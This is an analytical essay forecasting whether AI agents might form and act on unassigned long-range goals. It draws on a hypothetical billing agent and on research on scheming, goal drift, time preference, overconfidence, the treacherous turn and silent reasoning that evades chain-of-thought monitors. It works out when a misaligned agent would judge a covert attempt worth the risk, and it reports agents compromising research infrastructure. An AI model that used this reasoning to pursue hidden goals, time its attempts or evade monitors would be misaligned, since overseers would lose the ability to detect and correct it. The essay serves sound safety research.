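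METR used interviews and an AI model's estimates to calculate that people needed about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500, for each 1% gain in speed. It then gave six AI models a budget of $10,000 each. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while people would have gained about 4% for $10,000 at that estimated rate.

The models' expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300, enough to pay for about 22 hours of human work at METR's assumed wage. This is only one task, and METR considers the human cost very uncertain. But people had already made the training program more than 20 times as fast, so the easy improvements were gone and spending more could not make up for a lack of good ideas.

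### Notes and handovers

An agent can get past most of these limits if it writes things down. Nijkamp and colleagues built a scaffold based on this idea and used it to reproduce a published reinforcement learning result. The work took ten days, and a person attended to it once a day.

A clock started a new session of the main agent about once an hour, on average, over the eight days the clock ran. The agent began each session by reading a short file on the current state of the work, then the person's earlier decisions, the plan, the open questions and the current experiments. It then decided what to do next, acted, and wrote a new version of the short file. The software kept the session open until the agent had saved the new version.

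The main agent handed much of the work to other agents, each time with a written brief that stated the task, its purpose, the files to read, the constraints and what to return. For open-ended work, the agent doing it also recorded its plan before every trial and the result afterwards, while the main agent sent new instructions every half hour. Training a large model still took 958 seconds per step after three sessions without these half-hourly instructions, and one session with them cut that to 180 seconds.

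The notes also changed the agents' later behavior without any retraining of the underlying models. One agent that was watching a job stopped before the job ended, which left expensive machines idle. The main agent then warned every new agent against this in its written briefs. After the failure happened again, the scaffold gained a rule that made it impossible for an agent to stop while its job was running, and the failure did not recur.

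Over the ten days, the main agent woke 211 times, and 438 worker sessions carried out its tasks. The system ran about 40 experiments and reproduced the published result. It also referred 25 matters to the person, who kept the final say on nine decisions. Nijkamp and colleagues call the project an existence proof because it was a single deployment. They did not run the same project with a simpler scaffold, so nobody knows how much their design contributed.

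The same technique would help the billing agent with its ten-minute sessions. If the agent used four minutes of each session to read and write notes, it would have six left for the rebuilding, so the eight hours of work would take 80 sessions, or four days at 20 sessions a day. The agent would have to neglect its assigned tasks or do them very quickly, and its notes would remain where an employee could read them.

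Chen and colleagues conclude from their survey that the scaffold often limits the length of task an agent can complete. The same model finishes measurably longer tasks with a better scaffold. They list separating the model's contribution from the scaffold's as an open measurement problem.

METR's comparison of its two testing systems, Vivaria and Inspect, suggests that the choice of system matters less when both are adequate. On METR's original tasks, GPT-4o's 50% horizon was 9.2 minutes with Vivaria and 6.0 minutes with Inspect, a difference of about 0.6 doublings. On the newer suite, METR found very small differences for the three models it tested on both systems. These tests measure single attempts at separate tasks, so they give little information about how much notes and handovers help on a project that lasts days.

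### A change of settings

Competence grows through a series of model releases, and even the large step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 only slightly more than doubled the task horizon.

Opportunity can grow much faster than the task horizon. In one afternoon, the company with the billing program could raise its session limit from ten minutes to eight hours, a 48-fold increase, or 5.6 doublings. At recent rates, the task horizon would take 20 to 22 months to grow that much. An administrator could cause a similar jump in opportunity without changing the model, by turning on permanent notes or giving the agent access to the billing code.

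The effect depends on how much of the agent's competence went unused under the old settings. If the company raised the limit when the agent's 50% horizon was 16 hours, a first attempt at the rebuilding would have an 18–32% chance of success, based on METR's curves. If it waited until the horizon was 64 hours, the chance would be 60–65%. OpenAI's workplace figures suggest lower odds on both dates, but the agent would still be more capable on its first attempt after the longer wait.

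Companies have good reasons to loosen these limits. In a survey of 101 research staff at OpenAI, the median respondent would have given up 40% of the team's headcount to keep advanced coding agents for three months. When asked separately about computing power, the median respondent would have given up 30%. In another internal poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer equipped with a model from 2024. People who value agents this highly are likely to give them longer runs and wider access as soon as the agents can make use of both, even if half of the longer tasks still fail.

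The limits can also tighten suddenly, even when the models are as capable as before. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI discovered that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and on 20 July 2026 it shut down the service on which it was training them, so they could no longer run.

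## Would AI systems have long-range goals to act on?

Longer runs and wider access let an agent act on an unassigned goal only if it has one. The billing agent has one by assumption. Much less is known about whether, or how often, training produces such a goal by accident than about how long a task agents can finish.

### What training can and cannot reward

Carlsmith's argument in *Scheming AIs* starts from the fact that, after an episode, training adjusts a model's weights in whatever direction would have raised its score. Events after the episode can't affect that score, so training never directly rewards a model for caring about them. It also penalises a model that gives up part of its score to influence them. In Carlsmith's example, a model has five minutes to solve a mathematics problem and spends them writing a letter urging the world to solve it within the next century. The letter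 might make an eventual solution more likely, but the model still scores badly.

This leaves room for beyond-episode goals, because training removes such a goal only if it lowers the score. The billing agent's preference doesn't lower its score in a ten-minute session. Carlsmith also sees a reason to expect goals without time limits, since a limit is an extra feature the model would have to learn. A natural goal for the mathematics model is to solve the problem it was given, and that goal doesn't expire after five minutes.

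A model may also learn a limit in steps or tokens instead of calendar time, which it may have no clear notion of early in training. For example, an agent that learns to finish its work within 100 clicks might take two minutes in a simulated office but about ten days in a real one, where it waits a day for a reply after every tenth click. Carlsmith thinks this mismatch makes goals that outlast the episode more likely.

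### Before and after a model understands its training

A model could acquire a beyond-episode goal before it has situational awareness, the knowledge that it is a model in training and of how that training works. The model in Carlsmith's gold-coin example might learn a goal of getting coins with no time limit, because it isn't aware of other episodes and rarely has to choose between coins now and coins later. Developers can still correct this by offering the model a choice between 5 coins now and 50 after the episode ends, and training it against choosing the 50.

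The remedy becomes unreliable once the model understands its training. Carlsmith imagines a scientific model that, late in training, develops the goal of understanding as much about the universe as it can. If offered a similar trade, it might choose the short-term option so that training would not change its goal.

Carlsmith also asks whether training might give a model with a poor short-term goal a long-term one, because the long-term goal would motivate it to play along and so score better. But training works through tiny changes to the weights, and each change has to raise the score. Carlsmith doubts that tiny changes to a man's brain could turn him from someone who mostly wants to be with his family into someone devoted to the distant future. He doesn't rule it out for models, because intuitions about what small steps can achieve are often wrong, as they were when people found it just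 as hard to believe that eyes could evolve.

Some accounts of misalignment add a stage in which a model reflects on its mix of habits and impulses and settles on one long-term aim, as some people do after studying ethics. Carlsmith is sceptical of the comparison because some people do demanding work with little interest in such reflection, and reflective people often still choose short-term goals.

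### Longer episodes

Developers who want agents with longer task horizons will probably train them on longer tasks, which makes episodes longer. Carlsmith points out that even month-long episodes put no direct pressure on a model to care about distant galaxies in the year five trillion. But he thinks longer episodes make beyond-episode goals somewhat more likely, because the model gets more practice at predicting and weighing distant consequences. He also has what he calls a hazy intuition that a model trained to look a month ahead is more likely to drop the time limit on its goals altogether than one trained to look five minutes ahead, but he doesn't know how to justify it.

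A model could have the goal of saving the billing program without having goals about the far future. That outcome is a month away, so a month-long training episode would include it, and training could directly reward planning that far ahead.

Such training would account for consequences over a shorter period than task horizons suggest. At five times human speed, an agent finishes a month of human work in 33 hours, so its score would reflect less than a day and a half of consequences. It would work continuously for a calendar month only on a task that takes a person about 3,600 hours, or almost two working years. If developers always trained on tasks as long as the current 50% horizon, they would reach month-long episodes about 6.5 doublings after the horizon passed 40 hours, or roughly two years later at recent rates. Tasks that involve waiting, such as for a customer's reply, would produce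 month-long episodes sooner.

### Short episodes with distant aims

A company that wants a model to maximise next year's profit can't train it on many year-long episodes, because there isn't enough time. It could instead score the model today on whether an evaluator thinks its actions will raise next year's profit. If this method works, Carlsmith notes, the company has deliberately created a beyond-episode goal, because the model pursues next year's profit even though its score never depends on that profit. If the method fails, the model may learn only to impress the evaluator.

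Training that succeeds in giving a model long-range goals may give it harmful ones. An evaluator may see that a plan will probably make a company successful in three years but miss the harm it will do to other people. Training that waited three years for the results could penalise that harm, but training on the evaluator's guesses would give the same score to a model that wants honest profit and a model that wants profit at any cost.

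Developers already commonly train AI systems to take some account of long-term outcomes. For example, they may train a chatbot to refuse to help with a bomb using training episodes that each last a single conversation, but they want it to refuse even if the bomb would go off ten years later. Carlsmith expects considerable pressure to steer AI systems towards long-term outcomes, both for profit and for safety.

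A long-term result doesn't always require a model with a long-term goal. Carlsmith gives the example of someone who wants to make a billion dollars by the end of next year, legally and ethically. An AI system suggests one step at a time and aims only for a high rating on each one. If the person can recognise good steps without being able to think of them, the system's best strategy is to suggest steps that lead to the billion. The system's goal extends only to the next rating, even though the plan takes a year. The method fails if the person can't tell good steps from bad ones, and Carlsmith thinks people may well train models with long-term goals anyway.

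### Would a model that pursues reward look past the episode?

A model might learn to pursue reward itself instead of the results developers want. It could care only about reward in the current episode, or about reward for every copy of the model in every episode. A billing agent that cared only about the current episode would gain nothing from anything after its ten-minute episode ended. An agent that cared about later episodes might try to change how developers score them.

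Whether episodes affect one another largely determines which of these motives training favours. Suppose developers ask a model, in a separate episode, whether it cheated on an earlier task, and reward it for honesty. A model that cares about later reward might lose points by hiding a trick it hopes to use again. If several copies work on the same code and each is scored on its own part, a copy that stops to help the others scores lower. Tampering with future tests also takes time away from the current task and may bring a penalty. When developers keep episodes isolated, these disadvantages mostly disappear, and concern for later reward can survive training even if the model doesn't try to hide it.

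Other pressures favour goals that extend beyond the current episode. Models learn from text that uses one name for all copies of a model, which may encourage them to count every copy's reward. Developers also tend to reject models that misbehave in tests. This gives a model that cares about later episodes a reason to hide its misbehaviour from testers, while a model that cares only about the current episode has no such reason because it gains nothing by reaching customers. Caring about current reward and caring about later reward are also similar enough that further training, or notes left by earlier sessions, might turn one motive into the other.

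Present models may not fit either motive well. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* attributes much of their misbehaviour to a jumble of motivations that do well in training, rather than to a coherent misaligned goal or intentional sabotage. It compares the overall effect to pursuing apparent success on the task. Such an agent might fake a test result to make its invoice correction look finished, but it would have no plan for the billing program.

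### Do agents keep the goals they are given?

An agent with a long-range goal also has to keep it, and researchers have tested whether models keep goals given in a prompt. In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund. In the system prompt, which contains a model's standing instructions, they told the model either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The model then received news articles and emails that pushed it towards the opposite goal but never ordered it to switch. They scored drift from 0 to 1, where 0 meant that the model's investments followed its goal at least as closely as they did without this pressure.

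After 30 simulated quarters, drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for the profit goal and from 0.25 to 0.37 for the emissions goal. Drift fell significantly when the prompt specified that the assigned goal was the models' only goal.

In another test, models first pursued profits as a temporary means of reducing emissions, then had to switch back to the emissions goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet stuck closely to that goal even after 64 quarters of pursuing profits, which took more than 90,000 tokens. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters. Models were more likely to keep shares they should have sold than to buy the wrong new ones.

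To find the cause of the drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit-chasing phase with one long message that repeated a single token. Most models drifted much less, so distance from the instructions was probably not the main cause. When the researchers filled the models' earlier replies with random sentences, drift increased with the number of these replies. This suggests that models copy patterns in their own past behaviour, but most of the correlations supporting this explanation were not statistically significant.

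Newer models resist this kind of pressure far better. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, found almost no drift over 30 steps in any model they tested except GPT-4o mini. They then let the newer models take over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued its drift. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the original goal.

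Past behaviour could even outweigh new instructions. Menon and colleagues let models pursue profits for 15 steps, then rewrote the system prompt to make reducing emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to adopt the new goal, although the reasoning version of Sonnet usually did. Inherited context had quite different effects in a simulated emergency room than in investing, so the results may not apply to other kinds of work.

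Arike and colleagues tested whether goals persist, but they didn't test goals that models acquire in training. An agent that resists drift would also be more likely to keep a harmful goal. The inherited drift suggests another way an unassigned goal could last. If an agent's notes record weeks of work to keep the old billing program in use, a later session might continue that work even if neither its instructions nor its training gave it a reason to.

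### How do models weigh the present against the future?

Economists measure patience by asking people to choose between a smaller sum soon and a larger sum later. A common formula for the present value of a delayed sum is:

present value = amount ÷ (1 + *k* × delay in days)

A higher discount rate, *k*, means less patience. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) reports a *k* of about 0.013 for people and between a third and an eighth of that for language models. At these rates, a sum of money loses half its value when it is delayed by 77 days for people and by roughly 230 to 620 days for the models. An outcome a month away would keep 72% of its value for people and 88% to 95% for the models.

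This makes the models look patient enough to care about the billing program, but the measurements are unstable. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made a four-billion-weight model less patient and an eight-billion-weight model more patient. In an earlier study, *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?* (2023), GPT's choices implied discount rates of roughly 170–220% a year, depending on the language of the questions. At 200%, a dollar a year away is worth 33 cents. The 2026 rates imply 39 to 63 cents for models but only 17 cents for people, so the 2023 GPT model would also look patient next to the people in the 2026 comparison. Because the studies used different questions and formulas, they don't show that models have become more patient.

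*Utility Engineering* (2025) asked GPT-4o to choose between $1,000 now and various sums 1 to 60 months later. Its choices closely fitted a hyperbolic curve like the one above, which falls quickly at first and then levels off, so very distant rewards keep more of their value than they would at a constant yearly discount rate. But the main analysis left out models whose answers didn't form a consistent curve, so the result is weak evidence that models in general have a stable time preference.

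Prompts can change these preferences. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh et al., 2025) found that two reasoning models, DeepSeek-Reasoner and grok-3-mini, chose later payments when the prompt encouraged them to think about the future. Models that handled such prompts correctly also tended to favour the future when they answered as AI decision makers.

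Rios-Sialer and colleagues changed the preference inside a small model, Qwen3-4B. They located the parts of the model that influence its choices between short-term and long-term options and added a fixed pattern of numbers to its internal activity there. At the best setting, this made a long-term answer about 3.4 times as likely relative to a short-term one. Stronger interventions made the model's writing worse.

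A model can choose a distant option without planning for it. Rios-Sialer and colleagues also gave 30 models a deadline of one to five years and a choice between $20,000 in six months and at least $100,000 in ten years. Only the smaller sum could arrive in time. Qwen3-4B chose the larger one about half the time, mostly because of the order of the options. Only leading models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and members of the Claude family, got 95–100% right. The smaller Claude models relied on a simple rule that failed at longer deadlines.

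None of these models received money or had to give up anything to wait. A model could answer like a patient investor because its training text contains financial advice, yet never give up any part of its current task for a later result.

### Do failures on longer tasks point towards a goal?

If long-range goals became more common as tasks got longer, one might expect agents to fail more consistently, in ways that served those goals. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, found the opposite pattern. They gave models the same task many times, usually at least 30, and divided the errors into bias, which is the error of the average result, and variance, which is how much the results differ from one run to the next:

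error = bias² + variance

Their measure of incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. Suppose two coding agents each fail 10% of the tests on their code. If one always fails the same tests, its incoherence is zero. If the other fails each test in one run out of ten, its incoherence is 90%.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, coding and questions about AI safety. The models were more incoherent when they reasoned longer or took more actions. To check that this wasn't just because hard questions take longer, they also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were substantially more incoherent, although about equally accurate.

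In the Qwen3 family, larger models were less incoherent on easy questions and more incoherent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. The researchers also trained models to imitate an optimiser, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As model size increased, bias fell faster than variance, which suggests that the models learned the right objective sooner than they learned to follow it consistently.

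On the blog that accompanies the paper, Hägele and colleagues presented this as evidence about whether AI systems will systematically pursue unintended goals. The LessWrong user RobertM objected in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* that a model can have high incoherence and still make hardly any errors. In the coding example, if an agent passes every test with the same probability, its incoherence equals that probability. Raising its pass rate from 50% to 90% therefore raises its incoherence from 50% to 90%, even though its errors fall by four-fifths. But this doesn't explain the main finding, because agents do worse on tasks that require longer work, which would tend to lower their incoherence.

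In the comments on RobertM's post, the researchers conceded that "coherence" had confused readers and that their blog post overstated some of the implications. They said they had measured only how consistent errors are across repeated attempts. They defended the result, arguing that a stable wrong goal would show up as bias because the model would keep producing the same unwanted outcome.

But bias can also come from a lack of ability. On METR's tasks, repeated attempts by the same model usually all succeed or all fail. An agent that cannot repair a certain database will fail at it consistently, whatever its goals are.

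*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* questions the comparison of long and short attempts. For some questions, short arguments may plausibly support only one answer, while long arguments can support several. Longer attempts would then vary more because of the question, and that variation would be weak evidence about the models.

Some inconsistent failures may also be easy to fix. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* predicts that most of the incoherence comes from agents losing track of important information over a long run. It proposes testing this by repeating the information just before the agent's mistake and checking whether the agent then acts correctly, but it reports no results. If the prediction is right, better notes could make agents much more consistent without changing their goals.

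The experiments provide little evidence about a preference like the billing agent's, because most of them use tasks with a known correct answer and no opportunity to pursue anything else. The closest test was a set of open-ended safety questions. Claude Sonnet 4 gave a different answer almost every time it was asked about being disconnected, which is some evidence against a stable preference in that 2025 model. Hägele and colleagues also warn that if developers reward the wrong thing, the resulting bias could dominate as models improve.

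### Will the goal horizon follow the task horizon?

The goal horizon of the goals people assign will probably grow with the task horizon. A company whose agent can finish week-long projects will want results a week away, and will soon be tempted to set it targets for next quarter's sales.

Long-range goals that nobody assigned will probably lag behind task horizons. Training on longer tasks gives models practice at thinking ahead, but it directly rewards only consequences within each run, which is much shorter than the time a human would need for the task. The misbehaviour Redwood Research describes also looks more like an attempt to pass the current task than part of a month-long plan. Poor persistence will limit such goals less than it did in 2025, because newer models keep to a goal under pressure that made older models drift.

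The length of this lag is unknown. None of these studies measures how far in advance a model acts to bring about an outcome, so there is no doubling time for the goal horizon and no date to compare with those for week-long and month-long tasks.

Either horizon could also be long while the other is short. Carlsmith's step-by-step adviser could help with a year-long plan and care about nothing beyond its next rating. Conversely, a developer that began scoring its model on next year's expected profit might lengthen the model's goal horizon from minutes to a year in one round of training, even if the model could still finish only a day's work on its own.

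## Would such goals appear gradually or all at once?

Suppose training did give the billing agent its preference for the old program, and newer models share it as their task horizons grow. Whether the company would see failed attempts before a successful one depends partly on how the models' competence grows, but more on when an agent with this preference would think an attempt was worth making.

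### Reasons to expect early signs

Competence grows gradually. If the risk of failure is constant throughout a task, an agent's chance of completing a 40-hour plan takes about eight months to rise from 5% to 50% at recent rates of progress. An agent that attempted such plans regardless of its odds would fail often during those months. If each attempt is independent and succeeds with probability *p*, the agent will fail (1 − *p*)/*p* times on average before its first success, which is 19 times at 5% and four times at 20%.

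Long goals also have shorter parts. For example, the agent could spend four hours fixing the fault that customers complain about most, which might persuade the company to keep the old program a little longer. To succeed 80% of the time, an agent needs a 50% horizon of 12 hours for a four-hour job and 124 hours for the full rebuild. The difference is 3.3 doublings, or about a year at the fastest recent rate. Unrequested improvements to a program due for retirement could therefore be a very early sign of such a goal.

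The number of agents also matters, because the expected number of attempts is the number of runs multiplied by the share that include an attempt. If an agent runs a million times a month and one run in 100,000 includes an attempt, there will be about ten attempts a month. If each has a 5% chance of success, there is about a 40% chance that at least one succeeds, but nine or ten will usually fail. If people notice one failure in five, they will see about two a month.

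This average can mislead because all the runs may use copies of one model. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that training gave the model the preference, and that if it did, one run in 10,000 would include an attempt. The expected number of attempts is still ten a month, but the actual number is most likely zero and otherwise about 100.

### Reasons to expect none

A plan may be worthless until it is complete. A half-written billing program can't send invoices, so an agent that expects not to finish one has no reason to start. An agent's chance of success can also jump from none to good, as when a company lengthens its agents' sessions.

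The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a third reason in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In what he calls the treacherous turn, an AI system cooperates while it is weak and pursues its own goals once people can no longer stop it. The Alignment Forum's entry *Treacherous Turn* explains why behaviour might change at a certain level of capability. An agent that can't take what it wants by force does better by cooperating and trading, and one that can't resist being shut down or altered may also want to seem friendly. *Why would AI aim to defeat humanity* compares the problem to predicting a coup, which is also hard to observe in advance.

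A more recent version divides the future into two periods. According to Adler's review, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that the main difficulty is "the gap between before and after". In the first period, an AI system can neither kill everyone nor prevent people from changing its goals. In the second it could do both, so on this view engineers must get its goals right while it is still weak.

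The billing agent's plan is far more modest and doesn't require it to overpower anyone. The agent could still have a reason to wait if a failed attempt would leave it worse off.

### When is an attempt worth the risk?

Let V be the value of success by the agent's own standards, and C the cost of failure on the same scale. For the billing agent, failure might lead the company to retrain it so that it no longer favours the old program. An attempt with a chance of success *p* gives an average result of *p*V − (1 − *p*)C, while doing nothing gives zero. The agent should therefore try only if:

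*p* > C ÷ (V + C)

If failure is four times as bad as success is good, C is 4V and the agent needs at least an 80% chance of success. An agent that estimated its success rate accurately would wait to try until its 50% horizon reached about 124 hours. An agent that overestimated its horizon fourfold would try when its real horizon was about 31 hours, two doublings earlier. It would expect to succeed 80% of the time but would succeed only about 41% of the time.

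These figures assume a constant hazard. If we instead use the logistic curve through Claude Mythos Preview's horizons, the two agents would try at about 206 and 52 hours, and the overconfident one would fail 45% of the time.

The table shows how the stakes change the result for a 40-hour plan under constant hazard.

| Cost of failure | Chance the agent requires | Horizon at which a calibrated agent tries | Horizon at which an agent that overrates itself fourfold tries | The overconfident agent's real chance |
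|---|---|---|---|---|
| V/4 | 20% | 17 hours | 4.3 hours | 0.2% |
| V | 50% | 40 hours | 10 hours | 6% |
| 4V | 80% | 124 hours | 31 hours | 41% |
| 19V | 95% | 540 hours | 135 hours | 81% |

In every row, the overconfident agent tries two doublings before the calibrated one. This makes it possible to estimate the lead time, the time between the first visible attempts and the date when such attempts usually succeed. If "usually" means as often as the agent itself requires, then:

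lead time = doubling time × log₂(factor by which the agent overrates its horizon)

The company has no extra time if the agent is calibrated. If the agent overestimates by a factor of four, the company has about seven months at a doubling time of 3.6 months, or 14 months at a doubling time of seven months.

The stakes change how many attempts fail, but not the lead time. When the overconfident agent would lose little by failing, almost all of its first attempts fail. When it would lose 19 times as much by failing as it would gain by succeeding, only about one in five fails. Overconfidence therefore gives the weakest warning about the plans for which an agent has the most to lose.

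Harsher consequences would similarly deprive the company of some early failures it could have learned from. If it doubled the penalty for failure from 4V to 8V, a calibrated agent would wait for an 89% chance of success, which requires a horizon of 235 hours. The first attempt would come almost one doubling of the horizon later, giving the company more time, and would be more likely to work.

### Waiting for better odds

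The rule compares trying now with never trying, but a patient agent might also consider trying later. Suppose C is 4V and the agent has a 90% chance of success. Trying now is worth 0.5V on average. After another doubling, its chance would be 95% and an attempt would be worth 0.74V. Waiting is better unless the opportunity has more than about a one-in-three chance of disappearing first.

For the billing agent, it probably will, because the old program is due to be retired within a month. Waiting for a longer horizon would also usually mean leaving the attempt to a newer model that might not share the preference. A single model therefore has little reason to wait once its odds are good enough. An observer would see the threshold pattern if several successive models had the same goal and each judged its odds too low, until one judged them high enough.

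Agents that are right about their horizons on average might still try at different times. Suppose 1,000 agents have the preference and require an 80% chance of success before they try. Suppose also that half overrate their horizons and half underrate them, with about 16% overrating them by a factor of at least two and 2.3% by at least four.

| Actual 50% horizon | Agents that try, out of 1,000 | Chance that each attempt succeeds |
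|---|---|---|
| 15.5 hours | 1 | 17% |
| 31 hours | 23 | 41% |
| 62 hours | 159 | 64% |
| 124 hours | 500 | 80% |

The agents that overrate themselves most try first, so their attempts usually fail. The company would see a few failures before it saw hundreds of successes. But this requires different agents to make different errors. If all 1,000 were copies that made the same correct estimate, none would try below 124 hours and all would try above it.

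### Do models know what they can do?

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tested something very close to the waiting rule. The researchers offered each model nine coding contracts, one after another. A model earned $1 if it accepted a contract and succeeded, and lost $1 if it accepted and failed, so it should have accepted only when its chance of success was above 50%. The researchers chose the contracts so that each model could complete about half of them. A model that accepted every contract would earn nothing on average, while one that knew exactly which contracts it could complete would average 50 cents per contract offered.

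All the models overestimated their chances of success. Given those estimates, their choices came close to maximising expected value, with some risk aversion. The models therefore followed something like the waiting rule, but applied it to estimates that were too high.

Some models learned from experience. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half the contracts by the fifth offer, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 barely changed its behaviour and continued to earn almost nothing. Sonnet improved mainly by accepting fewer contracts, not by getting better at telling which ones it could complete.

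Barkan and colleagues also gave models 499 software tasks and asked for a new estimate of their chance of success after every use of a tool. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, although the researchers had expected the estimates to improve as the models learned more about each task. Reasoning models were no better than others at predicting their own success.

Errors were even larger on harder tasks. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used 100 software tasks that required changes to about four files on average. After one agent completed a task, a second agent running on the same model reviewed the work and estimated the chance that it was correct. The last column converts the two rates into an overestimate of the task horizon, assuming a constant hazard.

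| Model | Predicted success | Actual success | Implied overestimate of horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 3.3 times |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 5.8 times |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 2.6 times |

The fourfold overestimate in the example is therefore realistic for models of that generation. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, these errors would give a lead time of five to nine months. This conversion is rough because it treats all the tasks as equally hard. The models also made these estimates after doing the work, whereas an agent considering a plan needs an estimate beforehand. Gemini's advance estimates were even worse, averaging 99%.

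The models were also poor at telling which tasks they would fail. Kaddour and colleagues measured how often a model gave a higher estimate to a task it would complete than to one it would fail. Before starting work, GPT did so 62% of the time, Claude 64% and Gemini 53%, where guessing would give 50%. Estimates made after reviewing the finished work were slightly less informative, though the differences were not statistically significant.

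When the researchers asked agents partway through a task how confident they were, their confidence mostly fell as the work went on, unlike in the Sonnet tests. It fell about as much on tasks that succeeded as on tasks that failed. An agent that acted on such doubts might abandon a rebuild that was going well and leave the code half-finished.

### Will overconfidence last?

Part of this overconfidence is easy to remove. Kaddour and colleagues applied a simple statistical correction to GPT's estimates, which reduced the average gap between its stated confidence and its real success rate from 42 percentage points to one. The correction doesn't help a model tell easy tasks from hard ones, but an agent that used it would lower its usual estimate from 73% to about 35% and would no longer try at a horizon of 31 hours.

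Asking the reviewing agents to look for bugs also reduced their overconfidence. Standard reviewers gave at least a 70% chance of success to 72% of the failed solutions, while reviewers told to look for bugs did so for only 45%. The bug-finding instructions lowered GPT's confidence about equally for successful and failed solutions. Gemini's and Claude's confidence fell more for failed solutions, but the tests were too small to rule out chance.

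Developers can also train for self-knowledge directly. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes a method that rewards an agent when its stated confidence matches the task's eventual outcome. The agent learned to recognise earlier which tasks it would fail, without getting worse at the tasks. The evidence comes mainly from small models in two text-based environments, and results in a third environment were inconclusive.

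Companies have good reason to want agents that can predict their own failures, because an early warning saves money. The same skill would also prevent many failed attempts at an unassigned goal, which could have warned companies that the agent had it. Barkan and colleagues think poor self-knowledge currently limits several risks from misaligned AI, but they warn that this self-knowledge could improve rapidly.

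For models like those in these experiments, some early failures therefore seem more likely than success on the first attempt, unless failure would be extremely bad for the agent. But the experiments used assigned coding tasks, so they don't show that a model would weigh an unassigned plan in the same way, or at all. If most misbehaviour comes from a jumble of motivations, as Redwood Research believes, agents may try things without considering the consequences, which would also produce early failures.

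### Would the planning leave a written trace?

An agent that waits might still reveal its plan if it has to reason in writing, because developers can search its chain of thought (CoT) for signs of trouble. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) examined models' internal activity to see how much of their later reasoning they had already planned. They found a "myopic horizon", in which models mostly worked out the next steps without a precise overall plan. Such a model would probably have to write down a plan for a 40-hour rebuilding.

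Newer models can do much more without writing out their reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, a post from September 2026, estimates that Astra has a 50% time horizon of 15 to 40 minutes in tests where it had to answer immediately, compared with three minutes for GPT-5.5. The researchers had earlier forecast a horizon of 30 minutes for the end of the decade.

The estimate depends heavily on how Astra is assumed to perform on tasks it wasn't tested on. It scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 benchmarks, so the tests gave little evidence of where its ability ended. When the researchers added ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail all of them, the estimated horizon fell from 2.5 hours to 19 minutes. Leaving out the benchmarks on which its performance didn't vary gave nine minutes instead.

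When a commenter asked what justified the assumption, the reply was that Astra already did badly on some much shorter puzzles. For example, it solved only 31% of the sudokus and 15% of the KenKen puzzles, which combine sudoku with arithmetic. These results make success on 96-hour tasks implausible, but they don't determine how many imaginary benchmarks to add. Adding three instead of ten, starting at four hours, would make the estimate 43 minutes.

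An agent that could reason silently for 15 to 40 minutes of human time would need 60 to 160 such stretches to do the 40 hours of rebuilding. It would have to carry its conclusions from one stretch to the next in notes, code or other output, most of which a person could read. If the silent horizon doubled every 3.6 months, it would reach 40 hours in about two years.

Deciding to wait takes much less thought than the rebuilding. One commenter argued that four minutes would be enough for a person to wonder whether to escape and to think of harmless-looking ways to investigate, and that a model could do this repeatedly during a long task. Another thought even an hour would be too short to make real long-term plans or evade good monitors, if AI companies were moderately competent. Both could be right, because an agent might decide its odds were too low without leaving a written trace, yet be unable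 to hide the work once it began.

Written reasoning is also becoming less reliable evidence of such goals. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought, and less likely to include incriminating information. These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors, so they show its ability to do this more than its tendency to.

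### Sudden success from steady improvement

AI researchers have had a similar argument about benchmarks. In 2022, Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities", such as multi-digit arithmetic, which were absent in smaller language models and appeared in larger ones, often abruptly. In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that much of the abruptness came from the scoring. If only an exactly correct answer counts, a model gets no credit for four correct digits out of five. Its accuracy on each digit can therefore improve steadily for a long time before it gets many whole answers right.

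A long plan can produce the same effect. The table assumes a 500-step plan in which each step has the same chance of success and the first error ends the attempt.

| Accuracy on each step | Average share of the plan completed before an error | Chance of completing the whole plan |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 20% | 0.7% |
| 99.5% | 37% | 8% |
| 99.9% | 79% | 61% |
| 99.99% | 98% | 95% |

An agent with 99% accuracy shows considerable progress when scoring gives partial credit, but looks almost useless when scoring is all-or-nothing. The company may care more about the all-or-nothing score, because only a finished program can stay in service. The jump from 8% to 61% is therefore a real change in what the agent can achieve, even though its underlying skill didn't change abruptly.

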